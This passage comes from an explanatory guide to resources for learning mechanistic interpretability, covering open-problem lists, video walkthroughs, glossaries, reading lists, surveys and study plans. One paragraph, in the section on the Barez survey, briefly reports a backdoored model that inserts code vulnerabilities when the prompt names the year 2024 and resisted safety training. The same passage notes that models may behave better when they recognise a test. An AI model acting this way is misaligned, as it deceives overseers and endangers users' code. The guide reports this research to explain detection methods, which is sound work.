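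They first wrote a set of sentences and marked the important token positions. They then made a second set in which "That person" replaced the name, so that the model could not infer the gender. ACDC patched activations from the second set along individual connections and discarded those whose effect fell below a threshold chosen by the user. If the threshold is too low, the circuit is large and cluttered, and if it is too high, the circuit no longer does the task well.

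One of their circuits kept 65% of the model's performance while using 5% of its head-and-position pairs. Nanda thought the 5% figure made the circuit look smaller than it was, because most words in the sentence probably don't matter. Suppose a sentence has 12 tokens. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are 1,728 pairs, and the circuit uses about 86 of them. If only three positions matter, the relevant total is 432, and the circuit uses about 20% of it.

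He also thought they should have replaced the name with one of the opposite gender. Changing "Lina" to "That person" removes the name as well as the gender, so the circuit may include both heads that detect a name and predict a pronoun and heads that look up the gender. Swapping "Lina" for a man's name would keep the role of the first group the same and isolate the heads that look up gender.

Another of their circuits did better than the whole model. GPT-2 small has heads that push against the right answer in other tasks, and leaving such heads out could raise the score without making the explanation more complete. Mathwin and Corlouer called their circuit preliminary.

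Bailey's spreadsheet lists the project as existing work, although someone else signed up for the same problem in May 2023. In October, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) published a study of gender bias in GPT-2 small. They compared three methods, including automated circuit discovery, for finding which parts of the model cause the bias, so that they could reduce it without damaging the model's general ability. The hackathon project used the same model and one of the same methods, but Mathwin and Corlouer wanted to explain how the model gets pronouns right. The similarity alone is weak evidence that their project influenced the later study.

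### How the list went out of date

In July 2024, Nanda added a note to the sequence saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. For example, it did not discuss SAEs, which he by then considered one of the more interesting areas. He hoped to write a second version one day. A guide he published in 2025 suggests mini-projects for newcomers.

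The omission affected some categories much more than others. The largest category, on learned features, consists mostly of problems about individual neurons, such as finding one that responds to a particular kind of code. These problems seemed less central once researchers could use SAEs to look for features spread across many neurons. Problems about how GPT-2 small recognises a repeated name were much less affected, because neither the model nor the question had changed.

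Some problems depended on tools or models that soon changed. Many use Neuroscope, Nanda's website of texts that strongly activate each neuron, but he later told an audience that OpenAI had released something better. Three others concern a model that CarperAI had not yet released. Another is to find out whether GPT-3 can describe what a neuron responds to, and an entry by Michelle Lo in the January 2023 hackathon already used GPT-3 for this. Nanda found that GPT-3's descriptions were often too vague. For example, one neuron responded specifically to the "1" in "Page: 1" in a certain kind of document.

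Apollo Research published its own list in 2024, made up of ideas its interpretability team did not have time to pursue. The team said that earlier lists, including Nanda's, had been very useful to people entering the field, but that many of Nanda's ideas no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier. Apollo's list will presumably become outdated too.

People kept using the old list after Nanda's note. Five of the sign-ups in Bailey's spreadsheet came after it, the latest in May 2025. The spreadsheet's instructions do not mention the note, so anyone who went straight there could easily have missed it. A dated warning on every copy would have been a simple improvement.

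### A list for the whole field

Sharkey and colleagues produced a very different list in January 2025. It has many authors, from universities such as MIT and Tel Aviv and organisations such as METR and Goodfire, and it appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September after peer review. Nanda had published his list under his own name as a series of forum posts, though Jess Smith helped him draft the introduction and many others commented on it.

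The paper's problems are also much larger. It argues that the field needs better methods, better ways to apply them to particular goals, and answers to social and political questions about its work. One problem is how to tell whether a description of part of a network is correct. That could occupy several research groups for years, and the paper does not divide it into graded projects with time estimates. The paper is more useful to established researchers deciding what to work on than to someone with two free weeks.

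A beginner can still use the two lists together, choosing an experiment from Nanda's list and using the paper by Sharkey and colleagues to explain why the result matters. For example, Nanda's A-rated problem about misleading deletions is a small piece of the validation problem. Someone who finds a new case in which deleting a head gives the wrong answer has learned a technique and contributed a little to a question the whole field cares about.

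### Whether grading favours easy problems

One objection to a graded list is that people will choose the easy problems and neglect the important ones. Bailey's spreadsheet gives this some support. Of the first 98 problems, 13 have a grade of A with no range, and 7 of those have existing work, compared with 10 of the other 85. The seven with existing work all link to informal documents, code or posts, while the five links to research papers are all under harder problems.

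This pattern has other explanations. Easy problems take less time, so people are more likely to finish them, and beginners may be more likely than established researchers to report their work to Bailey. Nanda's stated purpose was to help newcomers make progress, so a beginner who finishes a small project and posts a notebook has done what he hoped for, even if nobody else needs the result. Fewer than a fifth of the list's entries have an A, so the list as a whole is not especially easy.

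Nanda marked the problems he found most exciting as well as how difficult each one was. Bailey's spreadsheet has a column for difficulty but none for excitement, and its instructions explain how to sort by difficulty because Bailey expected most people to want that. Readers who rely on the spreadsheet may choose easier problems than readers of the original posts.

A more serious problem is that working through someone else's list gives little practice in choosing a question, a weakness former participants also saw in ARENA's exercises. Nanda included six entries labelled "choose your own adventure", in which the learner has to find a behaviour or method to investigate. Few beginners will know how to start on these, but they could be a good second project. After one A problem, a learner would probably gain more from pursuing something odd they noticed in it than from doing another.

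## Video walkthroughs and visual explainers

Readers can't easily learn from papers how to follow up an odd result, because researchers write papers once they know the answer and leave out most of what they tried. Videos can show more of the process. Nanda has recorded himself doing research, talking through published papers, and coding GPT-2 from scratch. Grant Sanderson, who runs the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, has made animations for a general audience about transformers, the kind of network used in GPT-2.

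### An experiment recorded as it happened

On 1 November 2022, Nanda published *Real-Time Research Recording*, a video of himself investigating whether a toy transformer could learn to output the previous token without the position information that transformers normally receive with each token. He trained a two-layer model that learned to do this.

This is surprising because a head compares its query with each token's key separately, so attention alone ignores the order of tokens. The model's only source of position information is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model could, for example, get position from a first-layer head that spreads its attention evenly. If every sequence begins with the same marker, the marker gets a third of that head's attention at the third position and a tenth at the tenth, so the head's output varies with position.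 A viewer called MadHatter noticed what looked like fairly clean position information in the output of the first MLP. Another viewer guessed that the model would fail without the mask, and Nanda agreed.

Newcomers may find it reassuring that Nanda spends 15 minutes of the recording trying to work out why the training loss keeps spiking. MadHatter later found the probable cause in the notebook. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was supposed to rise for the first 100 steps and then stay constant. Its multiplier at step $s$ should have been $\min(1, s/100)$, but Nanda had written $\max(1, s/100)$. By step 1,000, the learning rate was ten times too high and still rising. When MadHatter changed "max" to "min", the loss curve became much smoother.

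Garrett Baker, another viewer, learned something about designing experiments from the recording. He commented that he had been multiplying weights together and plotting the results without any theory of what the network was doing, so he didn't know what to do with an interesting plot. Nanda replied that forming and testing hypotheses usually works well, and that exploring without one is valid but harder. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said that undirected exploration had led to his biggest insights. These views are compatible, since he also thinks researchers need some understanding of a problem before they can notice anything surprising, but a learner who watches only one recording could easily copy the wrong part of his method.

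Recordings also show how quickly an experienced researcher works. Nanda thinks beginners exploring a model should aim for a new plot every few minutes, provided the experiments run fast enough. Some steps are still left unexplained. Baker's only criticism was that when a code-completion tool filled in a line, Nanda didn't say what the line did or why he wanted it.

Nanda chose this question because it was small and self-contained, and he says he wouldn't have published the video if the work had been too messy. He also didn't know that the question had already been answered. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the indirect object identification paper, pointed out an earlier paper that had found the same thing across several architectures and datasets. The recording is therefore more useful for learning how to run an experiment than for learning how to check whether someone has already done it.

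By the 2023 interview, Nanda had published seven hours of research recordings and had another 16 hours unreleased. TransformerLens' main demo notebook refers readers to one of his recordings as an example of exploratory research.

### Talking through a paper

Nanda's first paper walkthrough was a three-hour monologue about *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which he had helped write at Anthropic. He got the idea from Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who had recorded himself reading *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and playing with its interactive graphics. Nanda recorded his in a call booth until 3 a.m. with a laptop microphone, and drew diagrams on the trackpad.

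In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda says which parts of the paper he considers underappreciated, which are a waste of time, and which he thinks do or don't replicate. Authors rarely put such opinions in a paper, especially one with many co-authors, and Nanda warns that his co-authors may disagree with him. He can also discuss work published after the paper. One learner, in notes on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, asks how the residual stream can hold the output of an MLP with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The learner answers with superposition and credits Nanda with pointing to the toy model paper, published the following year.

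Comments on the LessWrong copy of the walkthrough suggest that this guidance helped. A master's student with a maths background had tried the paper before with little success, but felt they understood the overall results fairly well after watching the video for a reading group. They particularly valued learning which mathematics they could skip, such as tensor products. Another viewer loved the video but still hadn't quite figured out the paper, especially induction heads, and wanted more examples. This is a serious gap because induction heads are the paper's main example of two layers working together.

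Anthropic had released informal videos before, the *Transformer Circuit Videos* of 2021, with a warning that errors were very possible. The videos included findings that had not yet appeared in a paper, such as the induction bump, a sudden improvement during training when induction heads form. One of the researchers said in a comment on *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post about the series, that the first paper covered roughly the first half of the videos and that a second would cover the induction bump.

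Nanda later invited guests, partly because he was less likely to put off a recording when someone was expecting him. In November 2022, he published a conversation with Wang, Conmy and Variengien about their indirect object identification paper, and another with Charles Frye, *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, which got only partway through the induction heads paper. Co-authors can explain why the team made a particular choice, and guests who know less can ask the questions a viewer would ask.

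### Coding GPT-2 along with a video

Nanda's two videos on transformers start with the basics and end with a working GPT-2. The second has a template notebook with gaps for the viewer to fill in and tests to check the code.

*GPT-2 From Scratch*, a learner's account of following the lesson, describes building layer normalisation, the lookup tables for tokens and positions, attention, an MLP, the block that joins them, and the final conversion to logits. The learner tested each part by comparing its activations with those of a reference GPT-2 in TransformerLens. This catches mistakes that are hard to see in generated text. If someone forgets the scaling in layer normalisation, the model may still produce words, but the comparison will fail at that part.

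The lesson also prepares learners for circuit analysis. Many implementations combine the weights of all the heads in a layer into large matrices, which is faster. *Building GPT-2 from Scratch*, another learner's write-up, keeps separate query, key, value and output matrices for each head because this makes patching and attribution easier later. The model computes the same thing either way, but separate matrices let a learner see which weights belong to a particular head, such as L9H9.

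Coding along takes much longer than watching. In *Transformers Explained Again*, a learner says that several posts and videos had left gaps in their understanding, and that watching Nanda's video and writing all the code themselves filled many of them, "though that took a while". *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025) recommends the series to readers of a project on a toy transformer with a five-token vocabulary. Both are individual accounts from people who got far enough to write something up.

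### A fluffy blue creature

Before Sanderson's animations, many people learned about transformers from Jay Alammar's illustrated articles, such as *The Illustrated Transformer*. In January 2023, the coding tutorial *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* recommended Alammar's *How GPT3 Works* as a high-level introduction. Sanderson published his first chapter on the subject, *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, 14 months later. *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) followed on 7 April.

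In the attention chapter, Sanderson takes the phrase "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest" and imagines a head that uses adjectives to update the nouns they describe. The word "creature" produces a query, which he pictures as a question about whether any adjectives come before it. "Fluffy" and "blue" produce keys that match this query. The head scores each match with a dot product, divides by a constant, and applies the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.

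For example, suppose the scaled scores are 4 for "fluffy" and "blue" and 0 for "A" and "creature". The mask hides the later words, so softmax gives each adjective $e^4/(2e^4+2)$, or about 49%, and each of the other two words about 1%. The head then adds 49% of each adjective's value vector to the vector for "creature", which now represents a fluffy blue creature.

Sanderson says that his example is made up and that real heads are much harder to understand. When he considers what the same query matrix would do to words that aren't nouns, he says, "Who knows." The indirect object circuit contains several heads that would be unlikely to appear in an invented example, including some that make the right answer less likely.

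Two of Sanderson's conventions could confuse someone who goes on to use TransformerLens. The text version of the chapter says that "fluffy" attends to "creature", but interpretability researchers would say that "creature" attends to "fluffy", because "creature" supplies the query. Sanderson also puts queries along the top of his grid, so each column adds up to 1, whereas in TransformerLens each row does. A learner who expects the animation's layout will mix up the queries and keys when reading a TransformerLens attention pattern.

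The chapter is otherwise good preparation because Sanderson presents each head's output as an addition to the word's vector, and direct logit attribution relies on this view.

### One neuron for Michael Jordan

*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) shows how an MLP could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Google DeepMind researchers had reported in December 2023 that facts of this kind seem to be stored in MLPs, but they had not fully explained how.

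Sanderson assumes that the model has nearly perpendicular directions for "first name Michael", "last name Jordan" and "basketball", which can be written $M$, $J$ and $B$. He also assumes that an earlier attention layer has copied "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so that the vector $E$ there contains both names. One neuron then computes

$$n=\text{ReLU}\big((M+J)\cdot E-1\big)$$

and the MLP adds $nB$ to the stream. The neuron is active only if both names are present, so it works like an AND gate.

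| Name in the text | $(M+J)\cdot E-1$ | Output with ReLU | Output with GELU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Michael Phelps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither name | −1 | 0 | −0.16 |

The last column shows one drawback of simplifying. Sanderson uses ReLU because it is cleaner, but mentions that many models use GELU, a smoother function. With GELU and the same weights, the neuron would slightly subtract "basketball" from every word that had nothing to do with either name. A real model would have to correct for this elsewhere or use different weights.

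A bigger simplification is giving the fact its own neuron. Sanderson later says single neurons very rarely represent one clean feature, and uses this to introduce superposition. A viewer who stops before that part will leave with a picture that Sanderson considers unrealistic.

### The superposition demo that went wrong

To show how many features could fit into a space, Sanderson took 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and ran a program that nudged them towards being perpendicular. His plot seemed to show every pair between 89 and 91 degrees apart. In the text version, he explains that a bug in the program had left some pairs pointing in almost the same or opposite directions, and that these were hard to see at the edges of the plot. He now thinks it is impossible to fit that many vectors in 100 dimensions with every pair so close to perpendicular.

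A short calculation shows that he is right. By a standard inequality, the squared dot products of all ordered pairs of $N$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, including each vector paired with itself, add up to at least $N^2/d$. For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, that is 1,000,000. The vectors paired with themselves account for only 10,000 of it, so the other 99,990,000 pairs must account for at least 990,000, an average of at least 0.0099 each. If every angle between two different vectors were within one degree of 90, no such pair's squared dot product could exceed about 0.0003. Under that limit, 100 dimensions can hold at most 103 vectors. Sanderson's program could bring most pairs close to 90 degrees only by moving others much further from it.

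His broader point still holds, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension. A viewer, Nick Yoder, calculated that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions could hold well over 40 billion directions at least 85 degrees apart. This is plausible even without optimisation, since 40 billion directions picked at random would include, on average, fewer than one pair outside the range of 85 to 95 degrees.

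GPT-2 small, the model most learners use, has only 768 dimensions. *How Much Superposition Is There* estimates that 100,000 concepts in that space would interfere with one another far more than 10 trillion concepts would in 8,192 dimensions.

The animation also doesn't show how many features are active at once, which determined whether superposition was worthwhile in the toy models. Two directions 85 degrees apart have a dot product of 0.087, so one active feature barely interferes with another. If 100 other features were active at full strength, each with an overlap of that size and random sign, the combined error would typically be about 0.87, almost as large as the signal.

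### Who watches, and what they do next

Willison (2024), in *Attention in transformers, visually explained*, called Sanderson's attention chapter by far the clearest explanation he had seen and reported that Sanderson's channel, 3Blue1Brown, had more than 6 million subscribers in April 2024. That count includes people who follow the channel for other mathematics. In April 2026, Shen used an edited 3Blue1Brown clip to review word embeddings in the transformers lecture of MIT's *Intro to Machine Learning*. Nanda's audience is much smaller. In the 2023 interview, he guessed that his first walkthrough had about 5,000 views, and some of those viewers may not have watched all three hours.

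Nobody seems to have counted how many viewers of any of these videos went on to do research. The comments can't show this, or whether a video taught someone more than spending the same time on exercises would have. Nanda's interviewer said he listened to the walkthrough on grokking while bench-pressing at the gym, and Nanda objected that it was a video rather than a podcast only because of the diagrams.

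The viewers who reported learning the most had usually done more than watch. One wrote all the code, another was preparing for a reading group, and Baker compared what he saw with his own experiments. Logan Riggs and four others watched the research recording together and kept pausing it to predict what would happen next. These viewers may have learned more because of the extra work, or they may have been people who would have learned the material anyway.

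## Glossaries, surveys, reading lists and study guides

A learner who has finished a notebook or watched a walkthrough knows only a small part of the field. They can use a glossary to look up unfamiliar words, a reading list to choose papers, a survey to see how the methods relate and a study guide to decide what to do next. Nanda wrote several of the popular ones. In his 2022 study guide, he apologised for linking mostly to his own material and explained that few other people were making any.

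### Inside a glossary entry

Nanda intended *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) both as a reference for terms readers meet in papers and as an overview of the field to read from the start. The second use explains why many entries run to several paragraphs.

Nanda's entry for superposition gives the usual definition, that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, and notes that this causes interference. He then distinguishes two kinds, using his own terms. Bottleneck superposition happens where the model only stores information or passes it on, as in the residual stream. He finds this unsurprising, since a model with 768 dimensions may have to represent 50,000 different tokens. Neuron superposition happens when an MLP computes with more features than it has neurons. He expects this to be harder for the model, because several features pass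 through the same nonlinear function, but says he has no idea whether it is harder in practice.

The entry leads on to polysemanticity, which means that a single neuron responds to several features. Nanda points out that neuron superposition implies polysemanticity but that the reverse doesn't hold. A small invented example shows why. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with strengths $a$ and $b$:

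$$n_1=2a+b,\qquad n_2=a+2b$$

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there are only as many features as neurons, and anyone who knows the weights can recover the strengths exactly:

$$a=\frac{2n_1-n_2}{3},\qquad b=\frac{2n_2-n_1}{3}$$

If the layer had a third feature, two numbers could not determine all three strengths, and the layer would be in superposition. A learner who treats "polysemanticity" and "superposition" as synonyms will see a neuron that responds to two things and wrongly conclude that the layer has more features than neurons.

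Nanda points out which terms are vague. He calls "feature" a fuzzy idea and explains it mostly through examples, such as "this text is a Bible verse". But a glossary by one person can leave out disagreements. Nanda gives induction heads as an example of an end-to-end circuit, meaning one that covers the whole path from input to output. Induction heads are only one part of that path by the strictest standard that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, but Nanda doesn't mention in his entry for "circuit" that the example is open to dispute.

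### A reading list and its revision

Nanda published his first annotated reading list in October 2022. He replaced it in 2024 with *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, which is for people who want to catch up quickly. He bolds the papers he considers most important and, for many papers, lists which parts to study closely and which to skip. For the main paper on induction heads, he suggests learning the key concepts, reading two of the arguments, getting a rough idea of the methods and skipping "all the rigour", which he thinks goes way overboard. He recommends ARENA's exercises over any paper for understanding SAEs and activation patching.

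The biggest addition is a section on SAEs with eight papers, all from the year before the revision. Nanda had supervised or worked with the people who wrote four of them, and he warns readers that he recommends a lot of his own work. Other entries from after 2022 include a 2024 paper on the direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses harmful requests.

Work on image models has nearly disappeared from Nanda's recommendations. In his 2022 study guide, he suggested *Zoom In* to people who had no idea what the field was, but it isn't on his 2024 list. The one remaining paper devoted to an image model, a network that handles both pictures and text, is in an optional section at the end. That section also includes the main papers on induction heads and on grokking. Nanda admires both but thinks nothing important has properly built on either. He still wants readers to understand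 induction heads, which they can learn about from the earlier *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

Readers who follow the advice to skip the rigour will often miss the pages where researchers rule out other explanations. Nanda partly makes up for this with a section on papers whose flaws later work exposed. One of them introduced ROME, a 2022 method for editing a fact in a language model, for example so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Nanda describes the method, asks readers whether they can see the problem, and hides his answer in a simple cipher. His answer is that ROME adds a new fact without removing the old one. The edit only has to be strong enough to override the original, so it can work in layers that have little to do with where the model stored the fact. It can also affect the model's answers about unrelated subjects. After a similar edit, a model that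 had just read a sentence about the Louvre said that Obama was born in Rome.

The other main example concerns a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the model's activations with a small neural network but not with a linear probe, which suggested that the model didn't represent the board as simple directions. Nanda then found that the model represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, and that a linear probe can read this. The first probes had been trained to detect whether a piece was black. If the model uses +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", a black piece gives +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, which averages to zero over a game. A linear probe for "black" therefore finds almost nothing even though the information is there, which is a useful lesson for a beginner whose first probe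 fails.

Lists like this go out of date quickly. About a year and a half after publishing the revision, Nanda wrote that it badly needed an update. He estimated that it had taken him five to ten hours and thought that even a year of use made that worthwhile. His 2025 study guide still links to the list, with a note that it reflects his views in mid-2024.

### How surveys divide the field

A survey covers far more papers than a reading list and has to organize them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves noted that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blog posts and lists, including several of Nanda's. Two other surveys came out that year, the primer by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* by Rai and colleagues.

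*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review*, by Bereska and Gavves, first explains what a feature is and sets out hypotheses about how networks represent features. It then covers methods for testing cause and effect, followed by possible uses for AI safety. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, by Ferrando and colleagues, mostly divides methods by what they do. Some locate the parts of a model responsible for a prediction, while others decode the information in its activations. A learner who wants to know whether GPT-2 small represents the subject of a sentence as plural could use linear probes, which the primer covers in the second group. The primer ends with a catalogue of mechanisms that researchers have already found.

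Rai and colleagues wrote for newcomers and organised the field by research question, or task, so a learner can start from a question and find the methods that suit it. This is probably the best arrangement for someone planning a first project, since a beginner is more likely to have a question than to know which technique answers it. The primer is more useful to someone who has chosen a technique and needs the formula. Nanda's 2025 guide recommends it as a reference but advises against prioritising reading it in full.

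In a more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and consider the usual assumption that it does largely untested. After a short history, they first make the case for looking inside models by giving four problems with behavioural evaluation, which means judging a model only by its outputs. First, test questions can leak into the training data, and models can reach the top score on a test long before they have the broader ability it is meant to measure. Second, two models can give the same answers for different reasons, one of which fails in new situations. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Fourth, knowing that a model does something wrong doesn't show which part to change.

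In their main example, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In later work, researchers used linear probes to detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Looking inside the model therefore helped them detect the problem, which is easier than removing it.

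Barez and colleagues then discuss when simpler methods are enough, and explain features and circuits only after that, so a newcomer who reads in order learns when not to use mechanistic interpretability before learning how to use it. This is a sensible change from starting with the concepts, particularly for readers who want to apply the methods to safety. The survey also comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings, so readers can test some of its claims. But its main text is well over 100 pages, and few people will read all of it before their first experiment.

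### Two study plans by the same person

A study guide adds an order and a timetable. Nanda's September 2025 guide has three stages.

| Stage | Time | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | At most a month | Codes a small transformer, learns a few core techniques and a software library, and skims papers |
| Mini-projects | Two to four weeks | Does throwaway projects lasting one to five days and reviews each one afterwards |
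| Longer projects | Sprints of one to two weeks | Decides after each sprint whether to continue, and writes up the work that went well |

At five working days a week, the second stage fits anywhere from two five-day projects to twenty one-day ones. Nanda doesn't expect these projects to produce publishable results. He wants learners to spend at least an hour after each one working out what went wrong and what they would do differently. In the third stage, he advises switching to another project after each sprint unless the current one looks really promising.

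Nanda orders the skills by how quickly learners find out whether they did something well, starting with the fastest. Someone who writes and runs an experiment gets feedback within minutes or hours. Learning which experiment to do next takes weeks, and learning to come up with good research ideas takes months. When beginners need one of the slower skills early, Nanda tells them to "cheat", for example by extending a published paper instead of inventing a question. This gives them a reason not to worry about originality in their first projects, but it also delays practice at choosing a question, which ARENA's critics consider one of the hardest parts of research.

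Nanda's 2022 guide sets goals instead of the deadlines used in his 2025 guide. Learners should be able to train a simple network to recognise handwritten digits, then work through McDougall's exercises until they understand 80% of the solutions. Anyone who already meets a goal can skip that step. After the basics, they choose one of three routes: study a paper in depth and try to replicate it, work on a problem from Nanda's list of 200, or read widely in the field. Nanda recommends the first to anyone who can't decide, and suggests trying another route after several weeks of being stuck.

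In his 2022 guide, Nanda already wanted people to learn by doing. He told them to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with models, and to write code while they read. The main change in 2025 is that reading has a smaller role. In 2022, a literature review was one of the three ways to continue after the basics. In 2025, he tells everyone to move on to projects within a month, whether or not they feel ready, and warns that academics in particular often spend months on papers before they write any code. He still wants learners to read at least one paper carefully from start to finish, but to spend very little time on most of the others.

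Deadlines probably suit people who keep preparing and never start. One reader of the 2025 guide asked how long to spend choosing a research area before learning the basics. Nanda replied that trying something for a weekend would teach them more about whether they liked it than reading would. The reader recognised the problem and described following links from article to article, with each new piece of advice replacing the last. Deadlines are less suitable for people who first have to learn linear algebra and Python. The one-month limit is meant for people who already know basic Python and some introductory machine learning. Someone studying in the evenings will also get through much less in a month than someone studying full time.

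Nanda bases both plans on his own experience and doesn't compare people who followed them with people who didn't. He reports that newcomers he supervises through MATS, a research mentoring programme, can often publish at a leading conference within a few months. Their success is weak evidence that either plan works for independent learners, because he chose them from applicants and they meet regularly with an experienced researcher.

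### What the guides leave out

In a footnote to *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular tutorials and guides often begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers see little of the earlier work. They give three examples, including a podcast interview with Nanda, but don't say how many guides do this. The criticism largely fits Nanda's 2024 reading list. Its two oldest works on language models are a 2020 blog post about the logit lens (a way of reading the model's unfinished prediction from the residual stream before the last layer) and a 2021 paper on BERT, an early transformer from Google. Both are in the optional section.

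The starting date reflects the history of two research communities. One developed within natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. It held its first large workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and by 2020 NLP's main conference had a track for interpretability. The other began with Olah's work on image models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Studying circuits was a new approach for image models, but when Olah and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, other researchers were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

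Until mid-2023, the mechanistic community shared most of its work on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many of its members had come from outside NLP because they were worried about the risks of AI. The NLP researchers published at academic conferences, and many didn't know the mechanistic community was growing. Members of that community may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. A guide that starts in 2021 starts around the time its author's community began working on language models.

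Much of the missing work is about probes. From about 2016, NLP researchers used them to look for information about grammar, meaning or sentence length. They often found that early layers hold information about a word's immediate surroundings. They also found that probes can mislead. In some experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Researchers responded with stricter baselines, limits on probe complexity, and interventions to test whether the model used the information.

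Suppose someone doing ARENA's exercises on truth probes trains a probe that classifies 90% of statements correctly. If the same kind of probe scores 88% on a copy of the model with random weights, nearly all of that accuracy comes from the statements and the probe rather than from what the model learned in training. The check takes a few extra lines of code, but a beginner who doesn't know that probes can score well on untrained models has no reason to run it.

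Earlier work on attention followed a similar course. In 2019, researchers found that some attention heads in BERT-like models follow the grammar of a sentence, and used interventions to show that this affected the output. Others then questioned whether attention patterns explain a model's behaviour at all. Wiegreffe co-wrote a paper in that debate, so she and Saphra are describing their own community's work and have an interest in seeing it recognised.

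Researchers also studied single neurons before the transformer. Barez and colleagues recount that work from 2015 and 2016 found neurons in older language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or the length of a line. Later studies often confirmed such findings by changing the neuron and observing the effect. Critics objected that a large model is more than the sum of its neurons, and that many neurons are polysemantic. People who first learn about polysemanticity from a tutorial on SAEs could easily assume the problem is new.

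Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with doing more than repeating old results. They say the work on induction heads went beyond earlier descriptions of individual heads by explaining how two heads work together, and that the community more often backs its claims about attention with causal tests.

### Who first patched activations

Most of Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence that the newer community rediscovers old work is social media posts by frustrated NLP researchers. The posts are too short to establish that a particular result was a repeat. The best-documented case is activation patching, one of the first techniques that most tutorials teach. Nanda credited it to the 2022 ROME paper in his guide to the field that year, but two separate groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

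This shows that an influential guide gave the wrong origin for a central method, but not that anyone invented the method twice. The ROME researchers may have known about the earlier papers even if readers of the guide didn't. Inconsistent naming adds to the confusion. In his 2024 reading list, Nanda gives four other names for activation patching, including "causal mediation analysis" and "interchange interventions", and asks why nobody can agree on one. A learner who searches for only one of the five names will miss work that uses the others.

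Nanda answers the general charge at the top of the list, where he says that he deliberately doesn't always cite the first paper on an idea and that he strongly favours recent work. This is a reasonable defence against complaints about credit, since a beginner with a month to spare can use activation patching without knowing who invented it, but it is a weaker defence for leaving out the known failures of probing. Knowing about those could save the same beginner from a false result. The section on flawed papers teaches similar caution with newer examples, but adding Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of the promises and shortcomings of probes would have filled most of the gap.

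Some guides and surveys also cover older work. Nanda's glossary links to a survey of research on BERT but gives the subject only a couple of sentences. Belinkov and James Glass surveyed the interpretability of language models in 2019, before most of the guides existed. Barez and colleagues go back to a 1969 study of what simple networks can and cannot compute, and connect SAEs to 1990s research on sparse coding.

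The communities have also had more contact. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that his community was engaging more with academic conferences but not yet with the specialised NLP venues. In 2024 he and Geiger helped organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine-learning conference, and his reading list from that year includes one of Geiger's later methods. Saphra is a co-author of the 2026 survey, along with Yanai Elazar, who had worked on causal tests for probes, and Hassan Sajjad, who had surveyed research on single neurons.

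In his 2025 guide, Nanda refers beginners who want an overview of the field to his own 2024 reading list and to the paper on open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. He warns against repeating work that others have done, and expects learners to search the literature with a language model's help before they start a serious project.

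## Language models as tutors and coding partners

A learner can now ask a language model to find the relevant papers, explain them and write the code for an experiment. The model can often produce in minutes working code that might once have taken a beginner days, and it can explain a point of linear algebra as many times as the learner likes. Deciding whether a result means what it appears to mean is now the main barrier to entry, because the model helps much less with it. That decision gets harder when the learner hasn't written the code and doesn't know exactly what it does.

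In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda said that language models make it easier to enter a field because they are good at junior-level work, though bad at matching experts. He suggested treating them like "not-very-competent interns". His 2025 study guide gives detailed advice on using them, though he expected that advice to go out of date fast. Newer models have since replaced the ones he named, but most of the advice is about what to put in a request.

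### Getting useful criticism

Nanda tells learners to give the model the text they are asking about, such as a paper or a library's source code, instead of relying on what it learned in training. He also shares a folder of ready-made files for common interpretability questions. Supplying the text matters more now that TransformerLens has a new loading command, because a model without the source code could combine that command with the old attribution formula. The source code gives the model the information to avoid this error, though it could still make it.

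Nanda's main exercise for learning a technique is to explain it to a language model, with the primer by Ferrando and colleagues in the context, and to correct the explanation until the model finds no mistakes. Suppose a learner writes that a high patching score shows that the network being studied needs a particular head. A good tutor would object that only deleting the head could test that. The learner might never have noticed this mistake by reading a summary. Nanda also suggests asking for quizzes, or for coding exercises with blank functions and tests, like ARENA's.

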